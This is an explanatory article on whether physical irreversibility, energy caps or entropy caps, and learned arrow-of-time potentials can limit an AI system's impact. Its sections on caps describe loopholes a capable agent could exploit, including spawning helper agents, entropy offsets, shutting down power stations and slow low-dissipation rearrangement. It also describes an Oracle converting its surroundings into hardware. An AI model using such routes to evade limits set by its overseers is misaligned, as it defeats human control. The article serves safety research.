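# Physical and thermodynamic irreversibility as a basis for limiting the impact of AI systems

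## Impact limits and what "irreversible" means in physics

An impact limit restricts how much an AI system can change the world, whatever task its operators have given it. It combines an impact measure, which is a number for how much an action changes the world, with a penalty or cap on that number. Researchers in AI safety proposed such limits in the 2010s as an alternative to listing everything a powerful system must leave alone.

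Many of the effects people most want to prevent cannot be undone, and physics has an exact theory of processes that do not run backwards. This raises the question of whether physics can be used to identify, without relying on anyone's values, the actions an AI should not take. The answer depends heavily on what "irreversible" means, and physicists, computer scientists and ordinary speakers use the word differently.

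### The cauldron and the penalty

The usual illustration comes from the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which an enchanted broom pours bucket after bucket into a cauldron until it overflows. In *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) transcript of a 2016 talk at Stanford University, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a robot told to fill a cauldron. Its utility function, the score it maximises, is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect a capable robot to behave like the broom. The score omits everything else the robot's owner cares about, such as a dry workshop. The robot also never has a reason to stop, because it can always raise the probability that the cauldron is full a little further. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives the example of a broom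 that is 99.9% certain of success but still gains by fetching another pail, in case the cauldron has a leak.

One could add terms to the score for a dry floor, the furniture and the neighbours. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this looks unpromising: which variables matter is "value-laden", and a list of them will be long and probably incomplete. The entry offers the hope that "have fewer side effects" might have a much simpler core, so that an agent that disturbed little in general would also spare the things nobody had thought to list. According to the entry, nobody yet knows how to state that core compactly.

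Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility of the task, R is a penalty that grows with impact, and μ sets how much the penalty weighs against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has none. Without the bound, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. The bound solves the cauldron problem in theory, and the remaining difficulty is how to define R. Suppose a thousand more buckets would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9999. The gain is 0.0009, so any flood for which μR exceeds 0.0009 is not worth causing.

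### Baselines and coarse-graining

Most technical work on R uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. For example, a robot might have to cross a room in which a vase stands on a small table. A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The actions are steps in each direction and a "do nothing" action, which Naiff and Goel write as ∅ in *Low-impact agency* (2023).

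Measuring an agent's impact requires a baseline, the state or course of events with which one compares the outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility with a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through something like an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Other authors use the initial state, or what would happen if the agent stopped now. The choice of baseline changes which actions look harmful.

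The harder problem is that any two such worlds differ physically everywhere. Switching on a machine moves particles, those particles move others, and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the approach, and they address it with coarse-graining, a technique from statistical physics. A microstate specifies every particle's position and momentum. A macrostate is a set of microstates that someone treats as the same for some purpose, and coarse-graining is the choice of which ones to group. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of them belong to the same macrostate. R is then the largest difference, over all macrostates, between a macrostate's probability with the AI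 on and with it off.

Measuring an AI's impact requires someone to choose which variables count. The AI's own electricity consumption, for instance, cannot be one of them, because it would differ whatever the AI did. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes humans care about. A purely physical impact limit is an attempt to avoid that dependence. Thermodynamics also involves a choice of variables, through coarse-graining, but that choice does not appear to depend on human preferences.

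### The second law and the reversible laws beneath it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* gives the two standard forms of the second law. In Kelvin's version, no process can convert heat from a source at uniform temperature completely into work with no other effect. In Clausius's version, no process can transfer heat from a colder body to a hotter one with no other effect. Popular accounts usually give a third version, that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Roberts (2023), in *Does thermodynamics have a reversibility problem?*, denies that thermodynamics contains any such universal law. The theory implies a narrower result. Suppose a system goes through a process without exchanging heat, and a reversible process could then restore its initial state without amounting to perpetual motion. Then the system's entropy is no lower after the first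 process than before it.

Real processes do not reach equality. Norton (2016) points out in *The impossible process* that a perfectly reversible process would need its driving forces in exact balance, and then nothing would change. Real processes can only approach that limit, though they can come as close as one likes, at least above the molecular scale. Everything an agent does therefore produces some entropy, so a ban on producing any would forbid every action, including idling.

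The laws that govern the particles have no such direction. *Fluctuation relations* (2012), a pedagogical overview, illustrates this with a ball. If the motion of every atom involved were reversed at the end of the event, the whole event would play backwards. Similarly, if a vase fell off a table and broke, exactly reversing the motion of every atom in the shards, the floor and the air would send it back up in one piece.

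Ludwig Boltzmann reconciled the two by counting. He identified the entropy of a macrostate M with the logarithm of its size:

S = k log |Γ_M|

where |Γ_M| is the volume of microstates belonging to M and k is Boltzmann's constant. Put 100 gas particles in the left half of a box and remove the partition. The volume of available arrangements grows by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30, and the entropy by 100 k ln 2. Nearly every microstate of the confined gas leads to spreading, and of the microstates of the spread-out gas only a minute fraction lead back. A real box holds something like 10^23 particles. So the reversed motion is allowed, and it is rare enough that nobody will ever see it.

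The same counting works equally well towards the past, a problem that goes back to an objection Johann Loschmidt made in the 1870s. Applied to a half-spread gas, it implies that the gas was probably more spread out a minute ago, which is false. The asymmetry must therefore have another source, and the usual candidate is the "Past Hypothesis", the assumption that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. On Roberts's account, the arrow of time reflects either special initial conditions or an incomplete description. For example, a swinging weight slows down in the textbook equation because the equation leaves out the molecules that the weight warms. An engineer who chooses the state space of an MDP is also choosing an incomplete description, and so partly decides which processes will look one-way.

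### Entropy production along a path

For random processes there is an exact definition that works one path at a time. A path x is the sequence of states a system passes through. Let P(x) be its probability, and let P̃(x̃) be the probability of the same path in reverse order when one runs the experiment backwards. The entropy production of the path is

σ(x) = k ln [P(x) / P̃(x̃)]

*Ensemble and Trajectory Thermodynamics* (2014) shows that this ratio splits into the change in the system's own entropy and the heat that leaves the system divided by the temperature. *Stochastic Calculus Approach to Thermodynamics of Jump Processes* (2025) defines the total entropy production as the average of σ over all paths. This average is k times a relative entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how easily one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of another. Relative entropy is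 never negative, so the average obeys the second law even though σ may be negative for a single path.

Suppose a robot circulates among three rooms arranged in a ring, moving clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. A clockwise step is nine times as likely as its reverse, so it contributes ln 9, or about 2.2 in units of Boltzmann's constant k, to the entropy production. An anticlockwise step contributes −2.2. The average is about 1.76 per step, and it would be zero if both directions were equally likely. Suppose someone then films the robot and plays the film either forwards or backwards, with equal probability. *Upper bound for entropy production in Markov processes* (2023) gives the probability that the film is running forwards as 1/(1 + e^−Σ), where Σ is the entropy production of the path shown in the film. This probability is 0.9 if the film shows one clockwise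 step and 729/730 if it shows three.

Any MDP becomes this kind of random process once the agent has a fixed rule for choosing actions, and *Entropy Production for Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (2022) works out the theory for processes that move in steps. The number has a physical meaning only under an extra assumption, local detailed balance, which requires the ratio of forward to backward transition probabilities to match the entropy that the surroundings receive. The three-room map doesn't meet this requirement, since its value of 1.76 stays the same whether the robot's motor draws one watt or a thousand.

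A second condition comes from mechanics. Parrondo, van den Broeck and Kawai (2009), in *Entropy production and the arrow of time*, proved that total entropy production equals k times the relative entropy between the forward process and its time-reverse, for a wide range of starting conditions. The proof assumes that the system then settles into equilibrium, and the total depends on the temperature at which it settles. The same action can therefore produce different amounts of entropy, and the amount is undefined until someone specifies the final equilibrium.

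### When the reverse path has probability zero

If a path can happen and its reverse cannot, the ratio of their probabilities has a denominator of zero and the entropy production is infinite. Zeraati, Jafarpour and Hinrichsen (2012), in *Entropy Production of Nonequilibrium Steady States with Irreversible Transitions*, note that physicists have built experiments to imitate one-way transitions and that none has reported the infinite heat this would imply. Their explanation is that the backward rate is zero only in the model, while in nature it is tiny but positive. They derive a lower bound on the entropy such a step produces, which grows with the logarithm of the observation time because a longer wait without a reversal means the backward rate must be smaller.

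One bacterium on a plate will very likely become two within twenty minutes. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017) gives the estimated probability of two becoming one as exp(−10^11). This cannot be rounded to zero, because the theory would then require an infinite increase in entropy, when about 10^11 k is enough.

The forward probability in the ratio can also be zero, with much milder results. Murashita, Funo and Ueda (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Equalities in Absolutely Irreversible Processes*, call a process absolutely irreversible when some reverse paths have no forward counterpart. Their example is a single particle released from the left half of a box. In the reverse experiment, sliding the wall back in traps the particle on the right side half of the time, although no forward path starts there. The standard equalities of the field break down, but the average entropy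 production is only k ln 2.

An observer's record is always a coarse-graining, and coarse records can only understate entropy production. *Finite Measured Entropy Production Does Not Imply Finite Microscopic Irreversibility* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how large the understatement can be. A driven quantum oscillator sheds energy into surroundings at absolute zero and can never absorb any back, so its true entropy production is infinite. The measured value would still be infinite if the photon counter merely missed some photons, but it is finite and positive if the counter sometimes clicks when no photon has arrived. Absolute zero is an idealisation, so this infinity will not occur in a real device. But the measured value is only ever a lower bound on the true one, so a low reading from a coarse instrument does not establish that little irreversible change has occurred.

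The path formula for entropy production is awkward to apply to the models used to study impact limits. A typical MDP has a state "vase broken" with no action leading out of it. The formula assigns infinite entropy production to entering that state, and the same to entering "city destroyed".

### Four senses of "irreversible"

Suppose the robot knocks the vase off its table. People may call this irreversible and mean any of four things.

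They may mean that it produced entropy, which is a matter of degree. When a one-kilogram vase falls one metre, about 10 joules end up mostly as heat in a room at 20 °C, producing roughly 0.03 joules per kelvin of entropy, or 2 × 10^21 k. Almost all of this comes from slightly warming the floor, and very little from the disorder of the shards. A thousand shards, each free to lie anywhere on the floor at any angle, account for roughly 10^5 k, even if we distinguish positions an atom's width apart.

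They may mean that the process will not run backwards unaided. The path formula ties this closely to entropy production, since the odds against the shards reassembling themselves are of the order of e raised to the entropy produced in units of k. But a process that will not reverse unaided need not produce much entropy. If the robot carefully carries the vase to another table of the same height, the move can dissipate very little, yet the vase will not return by itself.

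A robotics engineer who calls a change irreversible is more likely to mean that no available action restores the earlier state. This depends on who is acting and with what tools. A robot with only wheels cannot mend a broken vase, one with glue may be able to repair it well enough to hold flowers, and one that can buy things can order a replacement. Whether any of these counts as restoration depends on what the state records. If the model records only "whole" or "broken", a replacement restores the state. This kind of irreversibility has little to do with entropy, since an intact vase locked in a safe that nobody can open is as far out of reach as a shattered one.

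The owner may mean that what mattered about the vase cannot be replaced. If her late mother made it, she would still have lost the one her mother made, even if she had an exact copy. She would not much mind losing a supermarket vase, even if the breakage were irreversible in every other sense. Thermodynamics does not distinguish between the two vases, which can be physically identical.

An impact limit based on physics has to connect one of the earlier meanings of irreversibility to something close to the owner's. The most direct proposal is to cap the energy an agent uses or the entropy it produces. Another is to learn the direction of time from experience, as a function of the state that rises on average as time passes, and a third is to penalise the variety of futures an agent could bring about. A nearly opposite view treats dissipation as reassuring, because an effect lost in heat and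 noise no longer affects anything. Reachability methods don't use thermodynamics and instead penalise an agent for making states inaccessible that would otherwise have stayed accessible. Related measures track what an agent is able to do, either by how much information its actions can carry to its own future states or by how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Sceptics hold that physics cannot determine the coarse-graining, so deciding which differences count still requires value judgements.

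## Limits on the energy an agent uses or the entropy it produces

The simplest limit that physics could supply is a fixed allowance of energy. Operators give an agent a task and, say, 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh), and the agent may do anything that uses no more than that. Operators could set an entropy allowance in the same way. Energy Q that ends up as heat in surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. One kWh is 3.6 megajoules (MJ), so at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, it adds 12 kilojoules per kelvin (kJ/K). A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so for a computer the two allowances are effectively the same.

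### The case for a cap in physical units

Energy limits are attractive mainly because people can measure energy use, whereas no comparable meter exists for side effects. An electricity meter records what a data centre draws and works independently of the AI's software. A fuse or a battery of fixed size can enforce the limit whether or not the AI understands it.

A cap in joules also avoids the value-laden list of things to protect that Arbital warned about, because it counts every joule equally, whether the agent uses it on a bucket or to knock down the neighbour's fence.

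The cap should also still work if the AI's model of the world changes. A rule about vases works only while the system has a concept that matches "vase", and a system that keeps learning may replace its early concepts with ones its designers didn't anticipate. Any accurate physics it learns will presumably still include a conserved quantity that plays the role of energy. Entropy is less robust to such changes because it depends on coarse-graining, though physicists who disagree about coarse-graining will still agree on how much entropy 3.6 MJ of heat adds to a room.

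Large-scale destruction usually takes a lot of energy. The Hiroshima bomb released about 6 × 10^13 joules, or 17 million kWh. *Toward a universal law of AI safety*, a short forum essay, argues that the main reason no individual or group threatens everyone's survival is that none can convert enough energy into action fast enough. The essay adds that this protection weakens when agents act through digital systems. Stephen Fowler, who proposes an entropy cap in *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, conjectures that economically useful tasks need a far smaller entropy budget than an existential disaster would. If that is right, operators could set the cap between the two levels without defining "disaster".

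### An oracle with 100 kilowatt-hours

On 27 January 2012 Stuart Armstrong posted *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. An Oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, was looking for suggestions for safe ones to ask. Even an Oracle might be dangerous, according to the forum's reference entry *Oracle AI*, because a system with the goal of answering correctly could convert everything outside the box that confines it into computing hardware.

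One commenter suggested opening each question with the limit "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)". That is 360 MJ, about the energy in ten litres of petrol. The commenter could not think of a really dangerous attack that this limit would allow, but expected that some existed.

The first reply pointed out that nothing literally consumes energy. Energy is conserved and spreads out in every direction, so the rule depends on what counts as "consumed", and defining that well might be as hard as giving an AI good values in general. The commenter asked whether entropy would work better. The answer was that every simple rule of this kind either has trivial loopholes or makes the AI responsible for much of the energy or entropy in its future light cone, which is everywhere a signal from it could ever reach. That amount would be huge and not meaningfully related to the harm the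 AI could do.

Another reply observed that 100 kWh is enough to create a second entity that does the work and brings back the answer. A defender of the idea thought the word "total" covered this. The response was that even a tiny action eventually influences the world by more than 100 kWh, and that no clear boundary separates such influence from deliberate manipulation.

One participant also worried about a regress, in which the AI uses resources to check that it has not used too many, then uses more to check the check. This seems the least serious of the complaints. As another participant answered, one can compute in advance an upper bound on the resources many search methods will use, and a fuse requires no checking by the AI.

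A later questioner on the same forum started from Yudkowsky's cauldron example and suggested penalising the additional energy an agent uses or entropy it creates, because highly destructive acts typically take a lot of energy. The reply raised difficulties that the Oracle thread had not: the agent would have an incentive to put out the stars, it might use "entropy offsets", and many ways of rearranging the world produce hardly any entropy.

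### What counts as consumed

The narrowest definition of an agent's energy use counts only what passes through its own machine's power supply. This is easy to meter, but an agent can evade the limit by getting other machines to use energy for it. *The King and the Wizard*, a blog post about software agents, separates the energy X that an agent uses directly from the energy Y that it can commission, control or access elsewhere. In the post's example, X is 0.01 kWh and Y is 0.5 kWh, so a meter on the agent's own hardware could miss about 98% of the total. According to the post, Y was close to zero for all AI systems until about 2025 because they had no way to commission computation.

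Operators could add Y to the agent's total wherever an invoice records it, but much of the energy that an agent releases is never invoiced. A robot that drops a lit match in a dry wood has used perhaps a kilojoule, while each hectare that burns releases several hundred gigajoules that the trees stored over decades. If the limit leaves out the fire's energy, it does almost nothing to stop the agent from starting forest fires. Counting that energy requires a theory of which later events the agent caused.

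Counting everything causally downstream of an agent would include far too much. A comment in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* describes the effects of turning on any computer that does important work. Its heat alters later weather, so people do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. All the energy those children ever use would then count toward the computer's total. The count would also include intended results. If people ask an Oracle to design a railway and then build it, the energy they use is downstream of the Oracle's answer.

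A narrower rule could count only the energy use that the agent foresaw or intended. Courts make similar distinctions when they judge people, so such a rule might be workable. But applying it would mean judging the agent's plans instead of reading a meter, and the best evidence about those plans is the agent's own model of the world. The cap would then depend on that model and could no longer be measured from outside.

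### Counting only the entropy above the do-nothing course

Suppose the penalty R in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, is all the entropy that anything produces from now on. The agent then starts with an enormous penalty that it did nothing to incur. The Sun alone accounts for nearly 10^23 J/K every second, which is several times 10^18 allowances of 12 kJ/K. The agent would therefore gain more by putting out the Sun one second earlier than by completing any task. No present system can do that, but the agent would have the same incentive to shut down power stations and anything else that uses up fuel. A hard cap on total entropy production would be useless because the stars would exceed it before the agent did anything.

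The natural patch is to count only the excess over doing nothing:

R = max(0, Σ(π) − Σ(∅))

The agent now gains nothing by producing less entropy than ∅ would, so it has no reason to put out stars as an end in itself. It can still offset the entropy it produces in one place by preventing entropy production in another, as with carbon offsets. For example, a city's power station that burns fuel at a rate of 3 gigawatts, all of which eventually becomes heat at 300 K, produces 10 MJ/K of entropy every second. An agent that shuts the station down for an hour lowers Σ(π) by 36 GJ/K. It can then produce three million times its 12 kJ/K allowance somewhere else while R stays at zero. R also doesn't include the city's loss of electricity during that hour.

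Fowler's cap has two sides. He offers it for the "Strawberry Problem", Yudkowsky's challenge of getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without anything strange or disruptive happening. The predicted rate of entropy production in the local region must stay close to what it would be if the AI did not act:

|Σ̇(π) − Σ̇(∅)| ≤ δ

Here the dot means "per second" and δ is the permitted difference. Shutting down the power station would break this limit, but not if the same fuel were burned in an open pit nearby, because the rule constrains only the region's total. It also does not cover anything that happens outside the region.

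One could rule out offsets by dividing the world into parts and adding up only the increases, so that a fall in one part cannot cancel a rise in another. The result depends on the size of the parts. If each part is a country, the agent can still use offsets within a country. If each part is a cubic metre of air, even one email will eventually change the weather enough to raise entropy production in a vast number of parts, and the penalty becomes huge for every action. A workable size may exist in between, but thermodynamics does not determine it, so a physical cap still has the coarse-graining problem it was supposed to avoid.

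All of these versions also require an estimate of Σ(∅), a course of events that does not happen if the agent acts. One respondent to Fowler's proposal called chaos the main challenge for every impact measure that relies on a comparison with such a hypothetical course of events. Fowler answered that a reasonably accurate approximation would be enough. He accepted that one can construct environments in which the approximation is arbitrarily bad, but thought the same was true of any safety proposal.

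That answer may underestimate how accurate the approximation has to be. An agent that uses 1 kWh over an hour produces entropy at about 3.3 watts per kelvin. A bank of cloud over one square kilometre can change the sunlight absorbed there by 500 megawatts, or about 1.7 million watts per kelvin. An error about the clouds is therefore half a million times larger than the entropy production the cap is meant to limit. The AI could assume the same clouds in both cases, which is surely reasonable for a small indoor task. But this assumes that the agent doesn't affect the clouds, which could be false if it manages farmland or air traffic.

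Doing nothing can also be harmful. If an agent is already running a furnace, the building may burn down under ∅. Designers could write an exception for such agents, then another for the next case, but according to the reply to the cauldron question, such patches tend to break. An AI that searches for the best plan within the rules is also searching for gaps in them. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky likewise expects a superintelligence to find causal routes to its goals that its designers did not have in mind.

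### Large changes at little cost

Even with perfect accounting, a cap restricts the wrong things. An agent allowed 1 kWh could not heat a 200-litre bath by 25 K, which takes about 21 MJ, nearly six times the allowance. But it could send 3,600 messages if a language model wrote each one and the whole operation, including the network, took a kilojoule per message. That many messages is enough to commit a substantial fraud or to spread a rumour that starts a bank run.

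The 1 kWh cap does not even prevent the flood in the sorcerer's workshop. Raising a thousand ten-litre buckets of water by one metre takes 98 kilojoules, so a broom that wasted four-fifths of its energy would use only about 0.14 kWh.

In theory the size of a rearrangement has little to do with its thermodynamic cost. If an object meets drag proportional to its speed, with coefficient γ, then moving it a distance L in time τ dissipates

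W = γL²/τ

so an agent that takes ten times as long dissipates a tenth as much. A sufficiently patient agent could swap the contents of every house in a city and produce very little entropy. Real machines do worse than this, partly because dry friction does not vanish at low speed and partly because the agent's own equipment draws some power P the whole time. The total, Pτ + γL²/τ, cannot fall below 2L√(γP). That floor is real, but better engineering lowers both γ and P, and an AI capable enough to cause concern would presumably be good at engineering.

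The agent can also draw on energy that is already in the world. The helper in the Oracle thread is an extreme case. If it could collect sunlight and copy itself, it would need the 100 kWh only to make the first copy and could use solar energy to make the rest.

Fowler's conjecture therefore has exceptions in both directions. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes around 14 kWh of electricity, so a cap that permits mass fraud would still rule out much ordinary industry. The conjecture is more plausible for disasters in which an AI expands its own hardware, such as an Oracle that turns its surroundings into computers, as long as the cap covers everything the AI builds. A cap might be worth having just to prevent those disasters.

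Fowler also suggests using entropy to monitor an AI's search for solutions. Erasing a bit of information produces at least a certain amount of entropy, so the entropy a computer produces sets an upper limit on how many search steps it has carried out, whatever its technology. He concedes that the limit is very loose, since it would allow many orders of magnitude more steps than today's computers could perform with the same energy.

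### Exergy and the entropy law

Environmental accounting tried thermodynamic indicators of harm before AI safety did. Its usual quantity is exergy, the most work one could extract from a substance or flow as it comes into equilibrium with its surroundings. The sea holds an immense amount of heat but very little exergy, because it is already close to the temperature of everything around it. Exergy gives "consume" an exact meaning, since processes destroy exergy although they cannot destroy energy:

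exergy destroyed = T₀ × entropy produced

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. An exergy cap is therefore an entropy cap in different units, and 12 kJ/K at 300 K is again 3.6 MJ. It answers the complaint that nothing consumes energy, but not the question of whose consumption counts.

In the 1990s Robert Ayres and colleagues, and separately Marc Rosen and Ibrahim Dincer, proposed using the exergy of waste to indicate its potential to harm the environment. Waste that still contains exergy is out of equilibrium with its surroundings and can drive further changes there. The indicator also allows hot water, smoke and solvents to be compared on a single scale.

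The standard objection to measuring harm by exergy is that exergy doesn't track toxicity. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin can be as little as a ten-millionth of a gram, which contains a few thousandths of a joule of chemical exergy. A cup of tea at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C contains about 2,600 joules, roughly a million times as much. Carbon dioxide has far less exergy than the fuel it came from, but it warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, which has nothing to do with its exergy. Kyrke Gaudreau, Roydon Fraser and Stephen Murphy objected in 2009 that exergy figures also depend on the analyst's choice of reference environment.

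In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued more broadly that material growth must eventually end, because economies turn low-entropy resources, such as fuels and concentrated ores, into high-entropy waste. Critics replied that the Earth is not an isolated system, since sunlight continuously supplies usable energy. With enough energy, they argued, people could in principle recover even widely dispersed materials, but Georgescu-Roegen denied that such recovery was possible. He thought low entropy was necessary for a thing to be useful but not sufficient, since a poisonous mushroom also has low entropy, so he did not treat entropy as a measure of value. He considered the true product of an economy to be the enjoyment of life.

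Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, apply a heat budget to AI as a whole. They oppose caps on what AI systems can do and would limit the planet's rate of heat dissipation instead. They write that rate as

Ė_total = Ė_base − Ė_opt + Ė_AI

where Ė_base is the heat human activity releases today, Ė_opt is the part that AI eliminates by making things more efficient, and Ė_AI is the heat from the AI's own computing. The total must stay below a ceiling, beyond which they expect irreversible ecological collapse. Their example of a saving is shipping. They estimate that computing the best routes for the world's more than 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kWh, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tons of fuel.

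The scheme is an entropy offset adopted as policy. Zhu and Zhu want an explicit exchange rate between heat from computing and the heat it saves elsewhere, and they count bureaucracy, political conflict and "human ego" among the sources of waste. They would delegate diplomacy and resource allocation to AI systems, so a very large transfer of control from people to machines would count as a saving. The ceiling also seems less pressing than they suggest. Direct heat from all human energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, whereas the greenhouse gases people have added since 1750 trap more than 3 watts per square metre.

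### Entropy production as something to increase

Zhu and Zhu want a ceiling, but they reject any attempt to halt the growth of AI. They believe that open systems "naturally evolve to maximize the flow and dissipation of energy across gradients", and that stopping this would go against the nature of life.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for faster technological growth, is founded on this idea. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter rearranges itself when an outside source drives it. They take the theory to show that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and converts it into more entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing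 this. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has no particular allegiance to biological life.

An impact limit that treats entropy production as damage would thus penalise much of what e/acc hopes for. The two are not exact opposites, because the hope stated in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is for greater and smarter civilisations that turn free energy into "utility", not for heat itself. Setting fire to every oil field would produce a lot of entropy quickly, but presumably no accelerationist would count it as progress. Both sides use entropy as a proxy, accelerationists for growth and proponents of a cap for damage.

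In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay from December 2023, the user dr_s accepts England's mathematics but disputes the conclusions e/acc draws from it. dr_s argues that even if nature did favour unchecked growth, that would not make growth right. The tendency also cannot be very strong if people can choose whether to follow it, as they cannot with gravity.

England's theory is also narrower than the movement's argument requires. It compares the probabilities of two end states for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. As dr_s explains, the comparison has four terms: how close each end state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each process runs backwards, how much work each process dissipates on average, and how much that dissipation varies from path to path. Higher dissipation makes an end state more likely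 only if the other terms are equal. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of work, so the theory does not apply to it. Even where there is an outside source of energy, life may not arise. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total sunlight, yet it has no life.

Some ethical writing uses "entropy" in a sense unrelated to heat. *Entropy-changing actions*, part of a formal system of information ethics, starts with a given ordering of states. An action decreases entropy if the state after it never ranks higher in that ordering than the state before. This definition can match any set of values, because the choice of ordering determines the values.

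An example in dr_s's essay is equally a problem for e/acc and for entropy caps. It involves a tree on a plot of land that only radiation can enter or leave. Sunlight ends up as heat at about 20 °C whether it strikes leaves or bare soil, so the plot produces entropy at about the same rate with or without the tree, apart from a burst when the dead wood rots. Thermodynamics therefore gives an accelerationist no reason to plant the tree, and an entropy cap gives an agent very little reason to spare it.

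## Learned arrows of time and the entropy of future paths

An energy cap gives an agent little reason not to cut down a tree, but anyone watching a film of the tree falling could tell whether it was playing forwards. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have tried to use this visible direction of time. They record many sequences of states, train a model to recognise changes that happen in only one direction, and penalise an agent for causing them. They don't have to tell the model what a tree is or why it matters. Another proposal measures the variety of futures the agent could bring about, rather than the direction of time.

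### A potential that rises with time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function h that gives every state of an MDP a number, chosen so that the number rises on average as time passes. They call it the h-potential. It is the function that maximises

E[h(s′) − h(s)] − λ E[(h(s′) − h(s))²]

where s and s′ are successive states in the recorded sequences. The first term rewards h for rising. The second is a regulariser, which stops h from growing without limit by charging for every change in either direction, and λ sets its weight.

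A small calculation shows what this objective does. Suppose a share p of the crossings between two states x and y go from x to y, and the rest go back. If h is higher by d at y, a crossing contributes (2p − 1)d − λd² on average, which is largest when

d = (2p − 1) / 2λ

With λ = 0.5, an even split between the two directions gives d = 0, a 90% share gives 0.8, and a one-way crossing gives 1. Entropy production depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two directions, which would be 0, 2.2 and infinity in these cases. The h-potential therefore rises by a finite amount on entering "vase broken", where the path formula gives infinity. But it doesn't reflect the scale of a change, because a single one-way step into "city destroyed" also raises h by 1.

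Rahaman and colleagues also tried a simpler regulariser that penalises the size of h instead of changes in h. With this regulariser, each state's h is proportional to how much more likely the agent is to be there at the end of a sequence than at the start. In a chain that always runs from state 1 through 2 and 3 to 4, states 2 and 3 get the same value, although the step between them is one-way. Penalising changes in h gives the four states evenly spaced values.

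To limit side effects, they subtract a penalty from the task reward r:

r̂ = r − β · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

β sets how much the penalty weighs against the task, as μ does in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. The penalty has no baseline, so the agent also pays for rises in h that would have happened without it.

### Vases, boxes and a car in a valley

The main experiment takes place on a 7 × 7 grid where each cell has an even chance of holding a vase, which disappears if the agent enters its cell. Rahaman and colleagues trained h on 4,096 sequences of random movement, each 128 steps long. On a new sequence, h jumped whenever a vase broke and otherwise stayed level. The jumps were similar in size, so h was in effect a count of the broken vases.

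They then trained another agent to reach a goal cell. It earned 1 point for each step closer and lost 4 points whenever h jumped by at least 5,000. With this penalty it broke fewer vases but also reached the goal less often. Some of those failures to reach the goal may have been unavoidable, since nothing guaranteed a route without vases. The cut-off of 5,000 apparently came from a plot that marked the breakages, so someone who already knew what counted as damage had to calibrate the penalty.

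In Sokoban, a puzzle game whose player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a player moving at random pushed a box against a wall, and it could fall again if the player got the box away.

In Mountain-Car, a standard test problem, a car moves back and forth in a valley. When Rahaman and colleagues added friction, h was highest for a car at rest on the valley floor. For a stationary car, the negative of h roughly traced the outline of the hills. Without friction, h was nearly constant and about ten times smaller.

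The result with friction shows that a high h does not mean anything has been lost. A car at rest in the valley has a high h because random driving usually ends there, but it can drive off again.

A final experiment compared h with free energy, which is the average potential energy minus temperature times entropy. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto proved in 1998 that free energy can only fall with time for a particle that jitters at random in a bowl-shaped potential. Rahaman and colleagues trained h on simulated particles and found that the average of −h closely followed the free energy. This is modest evidence of a deeper connection. Some agreement was to be expected, because they had trained −h to fall with time and fitted its scale and offset to match the free energy curve.

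### What misleads the potential

When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to what the agent observed, h began to track the clock. Every step then looked slightly irreversible, although most breakages still stood out. Random flicker, like static on an untuned television, did much less harm. The clock is the more realistic problem, because agents in ordinary use see timestamps, growing log files and draining batteries. A penalty that accrues at a steady rate gives an agent a reason to finish quickly, but not to act carefully.

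Skilled behaviour can reverse the order in which h ranks states. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi master, broken vases become whole, so a model trained on them may give states with more broken vases a lower h. They call such a policy, or rule for choosing actions, "demonic", after Maxwell's demon. They avoid the problem by training h on random actions, which are too unskilled to repair anything.

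Random actions are also too uncoordinated to do most of what people fear from a capable AI. Random typing will not produce a plan for a fraud or a design for a virus, so the recordings will contain no examples of either. The value of h in such states depends on how a neural network happens to extrapolate.

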